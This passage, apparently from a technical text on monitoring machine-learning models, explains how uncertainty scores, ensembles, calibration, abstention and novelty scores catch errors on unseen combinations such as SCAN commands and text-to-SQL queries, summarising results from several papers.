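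*Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) plots accuracy on each combination against its number of training images. Wang and colleagues used DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as sketches and paintings, and trained CLIP further on 80% of the images. Combinations with few training images had low accuracy, and median accuracy rose with the number of images. But the plot includes only the combinations on which CLIP had scored below 30% before this extra training. The relation would probably be weaker for the others, which CLIP could already recognise to some degree. A designer who set a threshold from this plot would overestimate how many images a typical combination needs.

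The designer of a monitor can make the same comparison without that selection by grouping held-out test inputs by support count and measuring the error rate in each group. The error rate is hard to measure for inputs with a count of zero, because ordinary test data contain few of them. The designer can get more by deleting a known combination from the training data and retraining the model, as in the experiments on criminal records and aircraft images. However, the error rate for the deleted combination may not hold for the next one. For example, an estimate from "turn left" would have predicted 90% accuracy for "jump". A signal from the model itself, such as its uncertainty about the input, could in principle distinguish between two combinations that both have a count of zero.

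## Using the model's own uncertainty as the alarm

An uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when the model spreads its probability over several answers. Because it uses these probabilities rather than counts of how often the parts of an input occurred together, it could treat "jump twice" and "turn left twice" differently, although both have a support count of zero. Nobody has to list features, name parts or choose bins, so the method also works on free text.

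Softmax and energy scores apply this idea to a classifier's single answer. A model that writes a sequence, such as a database query, produces a probability distribution for each *token* (a word or piece of a word), so the monitor has to combine these distributions into one score.

### Scoring a sequence

Suppose somebody asks a hospital database "Which patients are over 70?" and the model writes the query

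SELECT name FROM patients WHERE age > 70

The 70 in the question could mean years or kilograms. The model gives "age" a probability of 50% and "weight" nearly all the rest. It gives each of the other seven tokens 99%.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | (7 × 0.99 + 0.50) / 8 | 0.93 |
| Average negative log-probability | (7 × 0.010 + 0.693) / 8 | 0.095 |
| Sum of negative log-probabilities | 7 × 0.010 + 0.693 | 0.76 |
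| Lowest token probability | – | 0.50 |

The average probability is 93%, although the one token that matters has a probability of only 50%. With 39 routine tokens instead of seven, the average would be 98%. The sum doesn't dilute the doubtful token, but it grows with length, so a query of 76 tokens at 99% each has the same sum as this one despite containing no doubtful token.

*Entropy* uses the whole distribution at each step, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), where v runs over all possible next tokens. If "age" has 50% and one other token has the other 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If the other 50% is spread evenly over 50 tokens, the entropy is 2.65. A monitor can average the entropies over the sequence or take the largest one.

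In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) compared two measures of confidence, the average token probability and the lowest, in models that translate requests to a digital assistant into code. They measured *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. In a calibrated model, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. With the average, two of the three models had calibration errors of 17 and 18 percentage points. Using the lowest probability instead reduced their errors to 6 and 8 points. The third model's error was about 6 points with either measure.

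### When copies of the model disagree

A single network can assign 99% probability to a wrong token, so some monitors compare several networks. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. *Monte Carlo dropout* imitates this by running one network several times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time.

Suppose one network gives "age" a probability of 99% and another gives "weight" 99%. Each network's distribution has an entropy of about 0.06, but the average of the two distributions is close to 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Two networks that each split their probability evenly between "age" and "weight" would produce about the same average. A monitor can distinguish these cases by subtracting the networks' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged distribution. The result is 0.63 when the networks disagree and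 0 when both are uncertain.

### The 2021 test on unseen commands and queries

In *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021) tested these scores on SCAN's commands and CFQ's film questions. They trained small transformers and GRUs, an older recurrent design, from scratch. For unusual inputs, they used the benchmarks' test sets: new uses of "jump", new uses of "turn left", longer sequences, and the splits with the highest compound divergence. For ordinary inputs, they used a random tenth of the training examples, which they held out from training.

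The table gives the accuracy of single networks on the unusual inputs, followed by the detection results for average entropy. Each cell on the right contains the AUROC and, in brackets, the false alarm rate at 90% recall.

| Unusual inputs | Accuracy, transformer / GRU | One transformer | One GRU | Five transformers | Three of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" | 0.4% / 0.2% | 99.5% (1.4%) | 89.9% (38.9%) | 99.9% (0.2%) | 100% (0.1%) |
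| "Turn left" | 90.0% / 62.8% | 86.7% (40.8%) | 84.5% (51.5%) | 98.5% (4.2%) | 97.1% (6.2%) |
| Longer sequences | 0.0% / 12.1% | 79.8% (61.5%) | 93.6% (20.0%) | 93.0% (22.8%) | 97.3% (5.7%) |
| New compounds, SCAN | 1.7% / 20.9% | 88.1% (43.5%) | 91.0% (25.9%) | 96.8% (7.2%) | 99.5% (0.8%) |
| New compounds, CFQ | 17.0% / 9.4% | 92.9% (18.7%) | 93.3% (16.4%) | 95.9% (8.0%) | 96.7% (4.8%) |

Lukovnikov and colleagues' conclusion that simple uncertainty methods perform well in most settings is fair for ensembles but generous for single networks. The transformer got every longer sequence wrong, yet catching 90% of them meant also flagging 61.5% of ordinary commands. This transformer tended to write short outputs, and changing how it encoded word positions reduced the false alarm rate only to 41.1%.

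For longer sequences, summing the negative log-probabilities worked much better than averaging the entropy, reducing the single GRU's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.6%. But the sum rises with output length, so part of this gain may come from measuring length rather than uncertainty.

Dropout with five runs helped in most cases and required no extra training. On CFQ, it lowered the transformer's false alarm rate from 18.7% to 11.9%, but on longer sequences it raised the GRU's rate from 20.0% to 29.0%.

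Mixing the two architectures gave the best overall results, though the mixed ensemble has six networks instead of five, which may explain some of its lead. Five transformers did slightly better on "turn left". The transformer was better on "jump" and the GRU on longer sequences, and the mixture did well on both, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance which architecture suits the next kind of novelty.

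These figures would be worse in practice. Unseen combinations make up about 86% of the test inputs for "jump" but may be rare in real use. If one question in 100 were a new compound and the mixed ensemble performed as it did on CFQ, about one in six of its alarms would be correct. The false alarm rates also assume a separate threshold for each test set, which an operator could not choose in advance.

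### Unseen commands and wrong answers

The test counts every held-out command as a case to catch, even if the network answered it correctly. This makes little difference for "jump", because the networks got almost all of those commands wrong, but the transformer got 90% of the "turn left" commands right. On the "turn left" test, a detector that flagged every wrong answer and nothing else would have an AUROC of only about 55%. A detector that flagged every held-out command and nothing else would score 100%, though nine in ten of its alarms would be for correct answers.

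The single transformer distinguishes the two kinds of unseen command to some extent. Its AUROC is 99.5% for "jump" commands, which it nearly always gets wrong, and 86.7% for "turn left" commands, which it mostly gets right. An ensemble of five transformers reaches 99.9% and 98.5%. The ensemble detects unseen commands better, but unless averaging also changed many answers, most of the additional "turn left" alarms are unnecessary.

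The networks were also almost perfect on ordinary inputs, so any uncertainty stood out. Models for realistic tasks make mistakes on familiar inputs too, and their confidence is less informative.

### Confidence in larger models

Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that pretrained models that were well calibrated on requests to a digital assistant were overconfident when translating questions into SQL, the standard database language. As inputs became less like the training data, confidence and accuracy fell together on the assistant requests. On Spider, a collection of database questions, accuracy fell slightly while confidence rose. An uncertainty monitor would therefore be least likely to flag the Spider questions that differed most from the training data.

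Spider's smaller training set explains little of this. Reducing the assistant data to the same size raised one model's calibration error on individual tokens from 1.3 to 2.4 points, compared with 7.6 on Spider. Strict grading explains some of it, because a query counted as wrong if it used single instead of double quotation marks. Grading queries by their results reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

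Developers can correct a model's confidence scores without making them more useful for detecting errors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw confidence to the observed share of correct answers. On Spider, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 42 points to 4. The AUROC for separating wrong queries from right ones stayed at 71% because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order.

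To improve the order, Liu and colleagues generated 20 queries for each question and counted how often each clause recurred. In one example, the clause with the wrong column appeared in only 15% of the queries. Combining these frequencies with the model's probabilities raised the AUROC on two datasets from 67–72% to 72–78%. The method needs token probabilities and control over sampling, so they tested only open models.

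Recent studies of language models reach similar conclusions. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that the entropies of correct and incorrect programs overlap heavily, even when the score uses only the most uncertain tenth of the tokens. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, also describe models' confidence as a poor predictor of success. They greatly improved calibration on question answering with extra training that draws on the model's internal representation of ambiguity, but as Platt scaling shows, better calibration need not mean better detection of errors. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that, for SQL, rescaled probabilities work better than asking the model to check its own work.

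### Declining to answer

A system that *abstains* withholds its answer when its uncertainty is too high. Somov and Tutubalina (2025) tested abstention in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*. One of their test sets combines familiar SQL elements into query structures that never occurred in training. For most models, they measured a query's uncertainty by the highest entropy of any token. They fitted the rule for abstaining on a separate part of the same unusual data, which gave it an advantage that a deployed system might lack.

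The table shows the results of abstention for T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages for accuracy, detected errors and wrongly rejected queries.

| Test questions | Wrong without abstention | Share answered with abstention | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New query structures | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| Longer queries | 72% | 22% | 49% |
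| New databases | 29% | 32% | 17% |
| Medical records, some questions unanswerable | 29% | 65% | 4% |

On new query structures, the system refused about half the questions, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 26% to 20%. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. A system built on GPT-4 did worse, writing 86% of these queries correctly but returning correct queries for only about 1% of the questions after abstention. Somov and Tutubalina had no access to GPT-4's full distributions and had to use the average log-probability, which can hide a single low-probability token.

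Abstention worked well on the medical records, mainly because of the unanswerable questions. The models' uncertainty was more often high on these than on answerable questions for which they wrote a wrong query. Among the wrong queries, uncertainty did not increase with length or complexity.

The alternative to refusing is to hand the doubtful part to another system. Lin, Liu and Shang (2023) did this in *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* for a program that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, calculating a separate uncertainty for each node and link. Where the neural parser's uncertainty was highest, it was right less than half the time, while a parser with hand-written grammar rules was right more than 90% of the time. Giving the rule-based parser more weight in those places cut overall error by about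 35% compared with either parser alone. The method needs a second system whose mistakes differ from the first one's.

### Confident shortcuts

The main weakness of an uncertainty monitor is that a model can apply a wrong rule with high confidence. For example, a network that learned to recognise 7s by their red colour can answer "7" with 99% confidence when it receives a red 4. A support count for colour and digit would flag the red 4 if the monitor had the correct digit, but the network's probabilities would not trigger an alarm.

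An ensemble helps only if its members learn different rules. Five networks trained on the same images may all rely on colour, and if each is 99% confident in the same answer, their average confidence is also 99%. Different architectures may learn different rules, but nothing in the training data favours shape over colour. Shared rules probably also limited the ensemble of five transformers on longer sequences, where its false alarm rate was 22.8%. Replacing some of the transformers with GRUs reduced the rate to 5.7%.

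The alarm can also depend on a shortcut. In training, "jump" is always the first word because it only appears alone, so a transformer might react to the word's new position rather than the new combination. When Lukovnikov and colleagues added examples with "jump" in other positions, the false alarm rate rose from about 1% to 4.6%. The alarm had therefore relied partly on position, but most of its detection ability remained.

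*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicts errors without using output confidence. It ranks combinations by difficulty before any input arrives, based on how much a network's internal representations of their parts interfere with each other. The ranking predicted errors in small transformers trained on 4% to 80% of SCAN's commands. But the method loses the main advantage of an uncertainty monitor, because someone has to name the parts first.

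### Adding a novelty score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compares uncertainty and novelty on the same data. The uncertainty score is perplexity, which rises with the average negative log-probability of the tokens. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of the output's embedding from the training data, minus its distance from a broad collection of other text.

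The perplexity of a summariser trained on BBC articles separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 42%, which is worse than chance, because the model was on average more confident about the unfamiliar articles. The novelty score had an AUROC of 96%. Some of the model's summaries of CNN articles consisted of the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

Ren and colleagues then tested how well each score predicted output quality, which they measured with human ratings for summaries and an automatic metric for translations. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the score ranks the outputs in order of quality and 0 if score and quality are unrelated.

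| Score | Summaries, familiar source | Summaries, all sources | Translations, familiar source | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Novelty | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Novelty scores barely predict quality when all the inputs come from the familiar source, but they add information when the sources are mixed. Even the combined score correlates only modestly with quality. The unusual inputs were texts from other sources, such as online forums, so the experiment doesn't show how much novelty scores would add for new combinations of familiar parts.

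The combined score in the table is the sum of two percentile ranks, one for the input's novelty and one for the model's uncertainty. An input at the 99th percentile for novelty but the 40th for uncertainty scores 139, less than the 150 of an input at the 75th percentile on both. A confident mistake on a new combination can therefore rank below a mildly unusual input.

A designer can instead learn the weights from examples of right and wrong answers, as Liu and colleagues do for clause frequencies:

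probability of an error = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ × uncertainty + w₂ × novelty),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The examples must include new combinations. On ordinary data novelty hardly predicts errors, so the fit would give it almost no weight. Deleting known combinations from the training data and retraining the model can supply the missing examples.

If that takes too many resources, the monitor can raise an alarm when either score passes its own threshold. This can catch a confident mistake on an unseen pair, and the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs is at most the sum of the two scores' separate rates. But it also flags every correct answer to a command like "turn left twice".
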